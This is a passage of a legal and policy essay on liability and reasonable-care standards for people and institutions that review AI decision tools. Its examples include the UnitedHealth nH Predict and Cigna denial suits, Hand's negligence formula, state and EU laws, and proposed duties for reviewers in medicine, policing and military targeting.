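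The court let the patients continue to claim that Cigna breached its duty to act in the interests of the people in its plans and violated California's unfair competition law. The patients also rely on an older California statute that requires licensed clinicians to decide medical necessity. On 30 October 2026, they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The parties proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027, so there may be no finding on what the doctors did for at least another year.

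### UnitedHealth and the predicted stay

The claims against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concern a reviewer's freedom to reject the software's advice. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before stopping. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

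UnitedHealth denies that the tool made such decisions. A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*). The company says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

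However, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee with that target could read the whole file and see that the patient still couldn't climb stairs, yet have little practical freedom to give him another week. The medical director who signed the denial might have been free to disagree, but she would have depended on the information those staff sent her.

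The families' complaint says that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that UnitedHealth reversed when patients appealed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had the strongest cases, so the figure is almost no evidence of the error rate among the other denials.

Government figures are better evidence. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 organisations that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. In June 2024 they refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and 95% of those appeals succeeded. The insurers therefore reversed about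 17% of all their refusals (18% × 95%), and some of the refusals nobody appealed may also have been wrong. Some reversals may have followed new information, but 17% is still a high rate for decisions about whether someone can get nursing care.

NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These figures do not prove that nH Predict was at fault. The report's summary does not mention AI, and it covers admissions, while the lawsuit is about when UnitedHealth stopped paying for patients already in care.

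In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, since UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The families can therefore win without proving that the algorithm was bad, if they show that the company promised them a human decision and let the algorithm decide instead.

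In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records that could settle who made the decisions about patients' care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to disclose how nH Predict works, whether it intended the tool to replace doctors' decisions, what its internal AI Review Board examined, and how it evaluated the staff who recommended care. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code or underlying data, but the staff evaluations are probably more useful than the code for establishing who decided.

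The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether the families may represent other patients. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) says they also want to recover a "price premium", the amount members overpaid for their insurance because of the alleged misconduct. If they succeed, a company that sold a doctor's judgment but did not provide it could owe money even to members whose claims it never refused. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

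### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. Insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but it may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients.

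Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Texas forbids automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska does not allow AI to be the only basis for a denial. Arizona's rule comes closest to requiring a person to actually make the decision, because an insurer could satisfy Nebraska's by adding a second, trivial reason. None of these states sets a minimum time for review, so regulators would have to use an insurer's records to show that its doctors weren't exercising judgment.

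State laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans with health insurance from an employer are in plans the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Federal rules also govern Medicare Advantage insurers, which since 2024 have had to consider each patient's circumstances. The government has told them that an algorithm's prediction alone cannot justify ending care. A physician or other suitable professional must review a proposed denial before the insurer issues it. The Lokken family's dispute shows why such a requirement needs evidence that the review took place, since UnitedHealth says its doctors were making the decisions all along.

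In January 2026 the government also began testing AI review in original Medicare, the programme it runs itself. Original Medicare rarely asks doctors to get approval in advance. It handled fewer than 400,000 such requests in 2023, while Medicare Advantage plans handled nearly 50 million. The six-year pilot, called WISeR, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes and some implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

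Medicare pays these companies a share of the money they save by preventing unnecessary treatment. Their reviewers therefore have a conflict of interest, because their employer earns more when they refuse treatment. Supporters can point out that useless operations harm patients as well as taxpayers, that the pilot excludes emergencies, and that the companies' pay also depends on the quality of their reviews. Even so, the government should check a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed, to find those that were wrongful.

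### Prescriptions without a prescriber

Utah has gone further and removed the clinician from some decisions. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs used to treat long-term conditions. The system asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history, and either renews the drug or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to renew opioids or other controlled drugs. The state temporarily relaxed its usual rules to allow the pilot.

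The argument for the pilot is that patients run out of pills while waiting for a doctor to approve a routine renewal, and a patient who stops taking a blood-pressure drug may have a stroke. Busy doctors may also approve renewals with little thought. A well-tested system that takes five minutes could be safer than a doctor who takes four days and barely reviews the request.

Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before patients received them. After that, the system could renew prescriptions without human approval. A check of 250 will reveal a common fault but may miss a rare one. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Reviewing samples of later renewals could give a more precise estimate, but it would find some mistakes only after patients had taken the drug.

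Suppose the system renews a drug that has become dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing. No doctor approved the renewal, so the patient cannot sue a doctor for approving it carelessly. He would probably sue Doctronic, which chose the system's questions, profits from the service and has malpractice insurance for the system. The pharmacist who dispensed the drug could also be liable if a competent pharmacist would have spotted the danger. Utah's agreement with the company does not settle whether a court should compare the system with a careful doctor, an average doctor or the best software available.

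A company that agrees in advance to pay for its system's mistakes gives patients a clearer route to compensation than a hospital that blames the radiologist who signed off. But insurance doesn't establish what went wrong, and the company's records may be the only evidence. The same question could soon arise outside Utah, because a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI systems prescribe drugs if the state authorised them and the FDA had approved or cleared them.

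## How does the law decide what care is reasonable when the tool is new?

When a tool is new, its users have no settled practice, so a court cannot look to them to learn what careful people do with it. The court has to work out from the risk how much care was due. American judges often start from two cases about boats that Judge Learned Hand decided.

### A formula from New York Harbor

In January 1944, workers from a tug failed to secure the barge *Anna C* properly at a crowded pier in New York. The barge broke loose, hit a tanker, sprang a leak and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, so the court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

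Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, found no general rule in the earlier decisions. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges in a busy wartime harbour during the short days of January, so someone was likely to do the work badly. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it lost part of its damages. Hand also counted burdens other than money, noting that an attendant who lives on a barge "must go ashore at times".

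The same reasoning works for the detective. Suppose ten more minutes of review cost a police force $17 and prevent one wrongful arrest in every 1,000 reviews, and that a wrongful arrest does $300,000 of harm, the sum Detroit paid Robert Williams. The extra ten minutes then avoid an expected loss of $300 (one thousandth of $300,000) for $17, so leaving them out is careless.

In this example *P* is the chance that the extra review prevents a wrongful arrest, not the software's error rate. A call to the employer could reduce the risk much more than another look at the same two similar faces, which may not reduce it at all. The formula also shows when he may stop. If spending another ten minutes on each review would prevent only one more wrongful arrest in 50,000 reviews, the extra time would cost $17 per review and avoid an average of $6 of harm.

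### Where the formula strains

A commentary published with Hand's opinion on Justia, a legal website, calls the formula "somewhat misleading" because people can evaluate each of its three variables in many ways. With a new tool, the probability is usually the hardest to estimate.

| Ten more minutes prevent one wrongful arrest in | Expected harm avoided per review | Is the $17 review due? |
|---|---|---|
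| 1,000 reviews | $300 | Yes |
| 10,000 reviews | $30 | Yes |
| about 17,600 reviews | $17 | Break-even |
| 100,000 reviews | $3 | No |

A force that has never measured its errors could be on any row. Measuring them is also a precaution. If a test costs $50,000 and the force runs 100,000 searches, the test adds 50 cents to each, and the formula would normally require it. But an injured person usually has to prove carelessness, so a force with no figures may be better off in court than one with bad figures. A judge can reduce that advantage by treating the failure to test as careless in itself.

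American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million, a $17 check before a strike is worth making if it prevents one death in about 590,000 reviews. Courts, however, often base compensation for a death largely on lost earnings. If they used those awards as *L*, an officer would owe less care to people in a poor district than to people in a rich one.

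Some critics reject weighing benefits against risks when they fall on different people, as when the public gets quicker arrests but an innocent man is jailed. They object that enough small savings for everyone else could outweigh even a terrible injury to him. Defenders of the formula reply that every precaution takes time or other resources. A detective who spends a day checking each match has no time for other victims, and a police force that refuses to compare these uses of time is still choosing between them. That answers the demand for unlimited care, but it doesn't show that money is the right measure or that everyone's convenience should count.

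A judge applying the formula also counts harm to everybody, whereas an institution watching its budget counts only what it expects to pay. Suppose one wrongly arrested person in 20 receives compensation. The force's expected saving from the extra review falls from $300 to $15, so it saves $2 by skipping a check that is worth many times its price. The expected payment to a foreign family hit by a bomb may be close to zero. The army still owes them care, but it has no financial reason to provide it unless states accept something like Crootof's war torts.

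### When a whole trade is careless

The other case, the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned the cargo on two barges that sank in a storm in March 1928 while two tugs were towing them up the Atlantic coast. The cargo's owners said the tugs should have carried working radios, because their captains would have turned back if they had heard the weather reports. LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper* recounts that four other tugs making the same journey sheltered behind the Delaware breakwater because of the broadcasts and the general look of the weather.

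Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios, and the others left the matter to their crews. Judge Learned Hand agreed that common practice is usually reasonable. But the Second Circuit ruled against the tug owners, and Hand wrote for the court that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

An insurer whose doctors sign denials in a second or two therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors do the same. A court may find the whole industry careless if an easy check would prevent serious harm.

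It can still be hard to prove what a slower review would have achieved. In the *Hooper* case, the four tugs that took shelter showed what a radio could do. If every reviewer approves in seconds, there is no slower review to compare with, and the claimant needs evidence from an experiment or planted errors instead. One careful institution can provide the comparison. West Fargo's police reportedly declined to act on the same match that led Fargo's police to Angela Lipps, and her lawyers can use that difference.

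Courts have good reason to give weight to common practice. People in a trade understand trade-offs that a judge doesn't, and the judge sees only the decision that went wrong. It also seems unfair to hold a reviewer to a standard that nobody had announced when she acted. These points are a stronger defense for a reviewer who followed her training than for the institution that trained her and set her pace. Courts already give common practice more weight in medicine than in other fields. In war, a test based on the reasonable commander could also become weaker if every commander approved targets in seconds.

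The ruling could also help supporters of AI, because it found fault with not having the new device. A hospital that refused software as cheap and dependable as a radio might likewise be at fault for not adopting it.

### Written duties for those who use AI

Judges decide what was reasonable after somebody has been hurt. Some regulators and legislators have tried to say more in advance.

The US federal rule *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. They must make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

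The regulator explained what it would look for in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). In judging whether an organisation tried hard enough to identify risks, it may consider:

- the organisation's size and resources;
- what information about the tool was available at the time;
- whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, or the organisation had altered it;
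- whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination;
- whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools.

A large hospital with its own computing department therefore has to do more than a village clinic. The letter lists human review as only one possible way to reduce risk, along with staff training, audits of real use, written policies and telling patients. It gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen, because some of these devices read too high on patients with darker skin. A hospital could teach staff about the fault, require them to look for other signs of breathing trouble, and audit whether they do. These steps would give a reviewer something to check that doesn't depend on the faulty reading.

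The duty to reduce risk covers only discrimination, not general accuracy, and whether it applies depends on the tool's inputs. If the radiologist's software uses only the image, the duty may not apply, even if the software misses more tumours in women. The separate ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply.

The duty to make reasonable efforts under section 92.210 took effect in May 2025 and appears to remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down gender identity provisions in the wider regulation. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists those provisions, and section 92.210 is not among them. In July 2026 HHS, the health department, ended liability under another civil rights law for practices that harm a racial group without intent to discriminate. Its announcement does not mention section 92.210, but the change suggests officials may be less interested in enforcing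 a duty to look for unintended bias.

Colorado passed a broader duty of care in 2024 but replaced the law before it took effect. The law would have required developers of high-risk AI systems, and the companies that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. A company that ran the required risk-management programme and assessed its systems each year would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May. The replacement has no duty of care and requires no annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

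The new law instead gives people a right to a second decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), people can ask for "meaningful human review" if software materially influenced a decision to refuse them a job, a loan, insurance, health care or certain other services. The reviewer must have training for the task and authority to change the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind the result. These requirements describe a real decision-maker much more closely than Britain's undefined "meaningful human involvement" does, although they include no requirement about time.

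A company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules adopted on 19 November list the relevant factors, including the possible harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of review, and the availability of qualified staff. This is close to Hand's formula, except that a company must support a refusal with specific evidence. If a review costs $50 and the person has lost a benefit worth $30,000, a company refusing on cost alone would have to show that fewer than one review in 600 would correct a mistake.

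Businesses and consumer advocates disagreed about how to tell whether software had influenced a decision. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an October draft of the state's rules that presumed influence if the decision-maker saw the tool's score and the decision matched it. The presumption applied even if a manager had also interviewed every job candidate. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), some participants in a hearing that month wanted the test to depend on how much the person relied on the tool.

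A manager's agreement with a score does not prove that she relied on it, but only the company can show what she thought. If she writes down her own view before she sees the score, the company has evidence against the presumption that she relied on it.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that some of the requirements are unworkable, that companies will get the final rules only shortly before they must comply, and that the state has published no estimate of the cost. The last complaint has force, because nobody can compare the burden with the harm without an estimate of the burden.

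The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but a court order has put enforcement on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and enforcement can't begin until 14 days after the court decides that request. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the order also protects companies from later action over violations during the wait.

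### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a defendant who has followed a published standard. For AI, that standard is usually the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Organisations that follow this voluntary framework assign responsibility for AI, identify and measure the risks of each use, and act on the results. Colorado's 2024 law offered a defence to companies that found and corrected their own violations and followed the NIST framework or a similar one. Texas has a comparable defence in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The HHS Office for Civil Rights recommends the framework to hospitals but does not promise that following it will be enough.

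Safe harbours give institutions a definite standard before anything goes wrong, which Hand's formula cannot do. They also encourage a company to look for its own mistakes, if finding one leads to protection and not just to evidence against it. A small clinic can follow a published list more easily than it can predict what a jury will consider reasonable.

However, a framework of this kind describes a process without setting a level of performance. A hospital could appoint a committee, write a policy and list the risk of missed tumours, and still give its radiologist six seconds a scan. If following the framework gave complete protection, those steps would be enough to prove reasonable care. A written standard can also lag behind new technology, as the tug companies did. If compliance instead created a presumption of reasonable care that the patient could rebut, for example with the hospital's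 own record of missed tumours, the law would keep most of the benefit and still allow the *Hooper* argument.

### Paying without proof of carelessness

All of these rules still ask whether somebody took enough care. Other schemes avoid that question, at least for compensation.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software from December 2026. Under it, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the maker was careless. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

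Under another provision, the maker's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A firm whose defective software missed a tumour could not reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the radiologist who glanced at the scan, although it might recover part of the money from the hospital. This weakens the firm's incentive to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone.

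Supporters of the directive argue that makers know how their software works and can spread the cost of harm over all their customers, while a patient can do neither. Opponents fear that presumptions will make firms pay for harm their products did not cause, and that small developers will leave the market.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody expects software to find every tumour, but the directive leaves open whether one miss in a thousand is a defect. The answer may depend on what other software and competent doctors achieve, so courts would still have to judge what performance is reasonable. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. Two nights in a cell would not count by themselves, so the arrested man would normally need another kind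 of claim.

He might have hoped for help from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It covered claims against people and organisations at fault, including those that used AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI produced or failed to produce. Supporters wanted victims in every member state to have the same help with proof. Critics said the proposal duplicated other laws and added uncertainty, and some thought it too weak because victims still had to prove fault. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal probably makes little difference to this man, because the proposal did not cover harm that followed a human decision merely informed by AI.

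Strict liability could go further by applying to the police force or hospital that uses the AI. That would give them a reason to consider how often they use the tool, which negligence law rarely examines. Suppose that after every sensible check, one in every 2,000 searches still leads to a wrongful arrest. If each wrongful arrest costs $300,000, the average cost is $150 per search. A careful force would pay all of this under strict liability but none under negligence, so strict liability might lead it to stop using the tool for thefts as minor as a $40 jacket.

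The strongest objection to strict liability comes from medicine. If software finds 30 more tumours but misses five that doctors would have found, the hospital must pay damages for the five and receives nothing for the 30. It might therefore keep an inferior method because that method's mistakes cost it less. The objection is weaker for wrongful arrests, because the person arrested gets no benefit from the search that led to the arrest. Strict liability may therefore suit policing better, although a police force that pays damages with taxpayers' money may respond less to the cost than a company would.

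A no-fault fund separates payment even further from whoever caused the harm. New Zealand's public accident scheme compensates people for injuries from medical treatment without asking who was careless, and in return largely stops them from suing. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund could compensate patients harmed by AI-assisted scans. If one scan in 50,000 led to a payment averaging $250,000, a charge of $5 a scan would cover the payments. Patients would get their money sooner, and lawyers would take less of it. The fund would also help when so many people contributed to a mistake that nobody can establish each one's share.

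But a flat charge costs a careless hospital no more than a careful one, so the fund would have to raise it for hospitals with bad records. Someone must also decide which injuries qualify, and for a missed tumour this could still mean asking whether a good radiologist would have seen it. The greatest loss might be the evidence that lawsuits bring out. Patients who accept a quick payment would never see records like those UnitedHealth must hand over, unless the fund had investigators with the power to demand them.

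## What would a standard of reasonable effort require of reviewers and institutions?

A duty is reasonable only if the person who bears it can perform it. The officer cannot work out how often her software is wrong, because she sees only some of its proposals and seldom learns who was in the houses. Her army can find out by testing the software. Testing cannot show whether a family is in a particular house on a particular morning, but the officer may be able to find that out. Some duties therefore belong to the institution and others to the reviewer, and most of the reviewer's duties depend on the institution having carried out its own.

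*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that proposes freezing borrowers' accounts and a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day. Even in eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The lender is still accountable for the frozen accounts, and the approvals are evidence that its oversight failed. That seems right if the reviewer had no chance to examine the proposals, but a reviewer who had time and didn't use it would also be accountable for that failure.

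War, policing and medicine have no agreed standard for reviewers, but published proposals cover most of what such a standard would need. The most practical is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It is designed for self-assessment in offices, so parts of it need adapting for a command post or a hospital.

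### Before anyone uses the system

The institution should first show that the system suits the job. Green (2022) proposes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that public agencies do this in writing before they adopt an algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Testing the software alone would not show whether a radiologist notices what it misses.

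The test should use local cases, because software that works well with one hospital's scanners may do worse with another's. It should also include enough cases that the software could miss. If the software misses one tumour in every 1,000 scans, a hospital that tries it on 1,000 recent scans has a 37% chance of seeing no misses. The hospital would learn more from 200 old scans of patients who turned out to have cancer. If the software missed 20 of those, it probably misses between about 7% and 15% of such cancers.

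Reviewers then need to know how often the system is wrong, and in which cases. The officer needs to know how many of the buildings it flags are not command posts, and that shared phones cause errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that it also matters which outputs reach a reviewer at all. If a hospital sends its radiologists only the scans that the software flags as suspicious, they cannot help the patients it wrongly clears.

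The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) likewise proposes a minimum "review budget" for safety-critical decisions. Neither proposal gives a number, but an army could find one by timing competent officers in exercises. If a proper check of a house takes 12 minutes, one officer can complete five an hour, and fifteen approvals an hour need three officers.

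Kasneci and Kasneci also want a named person to answer for the safety of the whole system. Gaube and colleagues listed who did what in a hiring example and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave problems to the other. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, tells organisations in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* to record how far people take part in a decision and at what stage. An organisation that does this honestly may find that its reviewer comes in too late to change anything.

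### When a case is on the screen

The reviewer's main duty is to check evidence that the machine did not select and that could show it to be wrong. The officer can ask for new drone footage. The detective can phone the employer, but looking again at the same two faces would not count. The radiologist can read the whole scan, including the parts the software did not mark, and compare it with an older one.

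A reviewer also has to know how the system usually fails. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants compulsory training with exercises based on past failures, and wants the review procedure reassessed whenever the software changes. A radiologist trained on last year's version may be watching for mistakes the software no longer makes.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that reviewers justify each decision in their own words. "Two armed guards at the gate in the 10.42 drone footage" gives an investigator something to check, whereas "confirmed command post" only repeats the software's label. A language model can now produce a convincing reason in a second, so the institution should also log which files the reviewer opened and when.

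Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse without penalty. The EDPS would also let her halt the whole system, without reprisals, if she suspects a general fault. Formal permission may not be enough. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people hold back for fear that the machine will turn out to be right. It also gives the example of Britain's exams regulator, whose advisory group had no power to change how an algorithm adjusted grades in 2020. The reviewer should also be able to refuse when she can't tell whether the system is right, and to pass those cases to somebody with more time.

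### After the decision

The institution should check approvals as well as refusals. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%. Suppose a general approved 300 strikes and 30 hit the wrong houses. A random audit of 30 strikes would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. Someone would still have to establish what each house had been.

Rechecking a fixed share of cases works less well for rare errors. If radiologists clear 10,000 scans and miss ten tumours, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of including none of the ten. The hospital would do better to recheck the earlier scans of every patient who later develops cancer.

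The EDPS wants institutions to trace the underlying causes of a failure instead of finding a scapegoat. Kasneci and Kasneci add that institutions should also learn from near misses. A detective who phones the employer and discovers that the match was wrong has harmed nobody, but he should still report the error because the next detective might not phone.

Kasneci and Kasneci also want institutions to decide in advance how much failure will make them withdraw a system. Suppose tests showed that 2% of the targets nominated by an army's software were wrong, and auditors check 100 new nominations every month. The army could suspend the software if the auditors found six or more errors. If the true rate were still 2%, they would find that many by chance about once in 65 months. If it had risen to 10%, each audit would have a 94% chance of triggering a suspension. A single error as grave as a strike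 on a school should be enough to suspend the software until investigators know the cause.

Someone needs the authority to act on such a rule. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a governance committee limits the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it and reports the fault to the maker.

### What would prove it

An investigator should be able to check each duty against a record that existed before anyone complained.

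| Duty | Who bears it | Record that would prove it | What changes with the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the system locally | Institution | Dated results for the software alone and with reviewers | Graver harm calls for more cases and outside testers |
| State its error rate and usual failures | Institution | The page reviewers saw, with the software version | Less time per case calls for a shorter page |
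| Set a caseload | Institution | Timed exercises and the number of cases per shift | Smaller where nobody can undo a mistake |
| Know the usual failures | Reviewer, after training | Her results on past failures | Less time per case calls for more practice |
| Look at independent evidence | Reviewer | Log of files opened and calls made | One quick check for a mistake that is easy to undo, more for a deadly one |
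| Record a reason | Reviewer | Entry in her own words before the decision takes effect | A voice note, or an entry soon afterwards, in an emergency |
| Refuse without penalty | Institution protects the reviewer | Refusals, what followed, and refusers' evaluations | Less doubt is enough if approval is deadlier than delay |
| Audit approvals | Institution | A sample with an independent finding on each case | A larger share for rare or grave errors |
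| Report incidents | Both | Dated log of errors and near misses | Within hours if others face the same danger |
| Suspend a failing system | Institution | Written threshold and date of suspension | A lower threshold for deadly errors |

When reviewers have too little time to check a decision, their institution has to do more of the work beforehand. An operator with seconds to stop a rocket, for example, cannot look for independent evidence, so the army has to test the system harder and limit where it operates and what it may fire at.

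If people can undo a mistake, some of the checking can wait. A lender can freeze an account and review the decision an hour later. A police force can release a man it wrongly arrested, but it can't undo the two nights he spent in a cell. A radiologist's mistake is easy to correct a week later but may be impossible to correct after a year, so a second reading within a few days protects the patient almost as well as an immediate one. A military strike can't be undone, so every check has to happen before it.

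### The officer, the detective and the radiologist

The army failed before the officer did, because it had not measured how long a proper check takes, warned her about shared phones or given her a drone. She could not verify the house in four minutes, and she should have written that in the record. If she was free to refuse, she should have, because the house would still be there in the afternoon. If headquarters would just have sent the request to another officer, she is mainly at fault for approving what she couldn't judge and not reporting the problem, and headquarters is responsible for the rest.

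The detective had time to make the one phone call he needed, and nothing his force did stopped him from making it. The force may also be at fault if it had no rule like Detroit's that requires other evidence before an arrest, or if it never audited arrests.

Whether the radiologist or the hospital is mostly at fault depends on the caseload records. She is if the hospital allowed her two minutes a scan and she used six seconds, but the hospital is if the queue left her only six seconds. A hospital can't reasonably promise patients that a radiologist will read their scans and then give her only enough time to glance at them. If a good trial showed that patients do just as well when nobody reads the scans that the software clears, the hospital could instead tell patients so, stop asking her to sign those reports, and take responsibility itself.

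The cases differ most in the harm a refusal can do. If the officer refuses the strike, the house stands until somebody learns more. If the detective waits, a thief may stay free for another day. If the radiologist rejects an all-clear, a healthy patient may have a needless biopsy. An officer or detective who has doubts should therefore hold off unless delay would lead to deaths, but a radiologist who has doubts should normally ask for a second reader before anyone alarms the patient.

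### Can people do what the standard asks?

Green would say that most such standards expect too much of reviewers. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasize that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

A ban on solely automated decisions encourages reviewers to approve the algorithm's decisions in name only. Green argues that giving reviewers discretion to override the algorithm doesn't help much either, because people are bad at judging which outputs are wrong, and so reject good advice and accept bad advice. Under policies that demand meaningful input, reviewers must understand the algorithm and not depend on it, and he finds little evidence that people can do this. He thinks these policies also do harm, because they make a faulty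 system look safe and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to junior staff.

He proposes that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, carry the main burden. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that its planned oversight works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. The agency would then have to publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

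The evidence supports Green's view of the average reviewer, but it does not show that review always fails. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Some remedies, such as making people decide before they see the machine's answer, have also reduced over-reliance in experiments. An institution should therefore have to prove that its own reviewers catch errors. If they catch 20% of the errors planted to test them, the institution may claim only that much protection and must justify the system on that basis.

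Until it has such proof, it could follow the EDPS, which says institutions should presume a system is automated if people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS gives as one example Durham police in England, whose officers officially made the decision but often followed a program that scored suspects' risk of reoffending.

Public approval is harder to require in all three fields. An army can't publish how it picks targets, though a committee of legislators could examine its case in private. Voters may also approve a police tool that helps most of them but leads to a few innocent people being jailed, so approval can't replace the evidence.

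### Shields, hindsight and defensive refusals

Institutions may use a list of duties to avoid blame, pointing to completed forms when somebody is hurt. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains why this is tempting. The EU's AI Act requires reviewers who are able to override a system, but a regulator mostly sees that somebody appointed and trained them. Training certificates would not have revealed the problem in one study he cites, where 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

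The standard should give results more weight than paperwork. A good policy on caseloads should count for little if reviewers catch only two of twenty errors planted to test them. An institution can rig its own test by planting obvious errors or warning its staff, so an outsider should choose the errors and the test dates.

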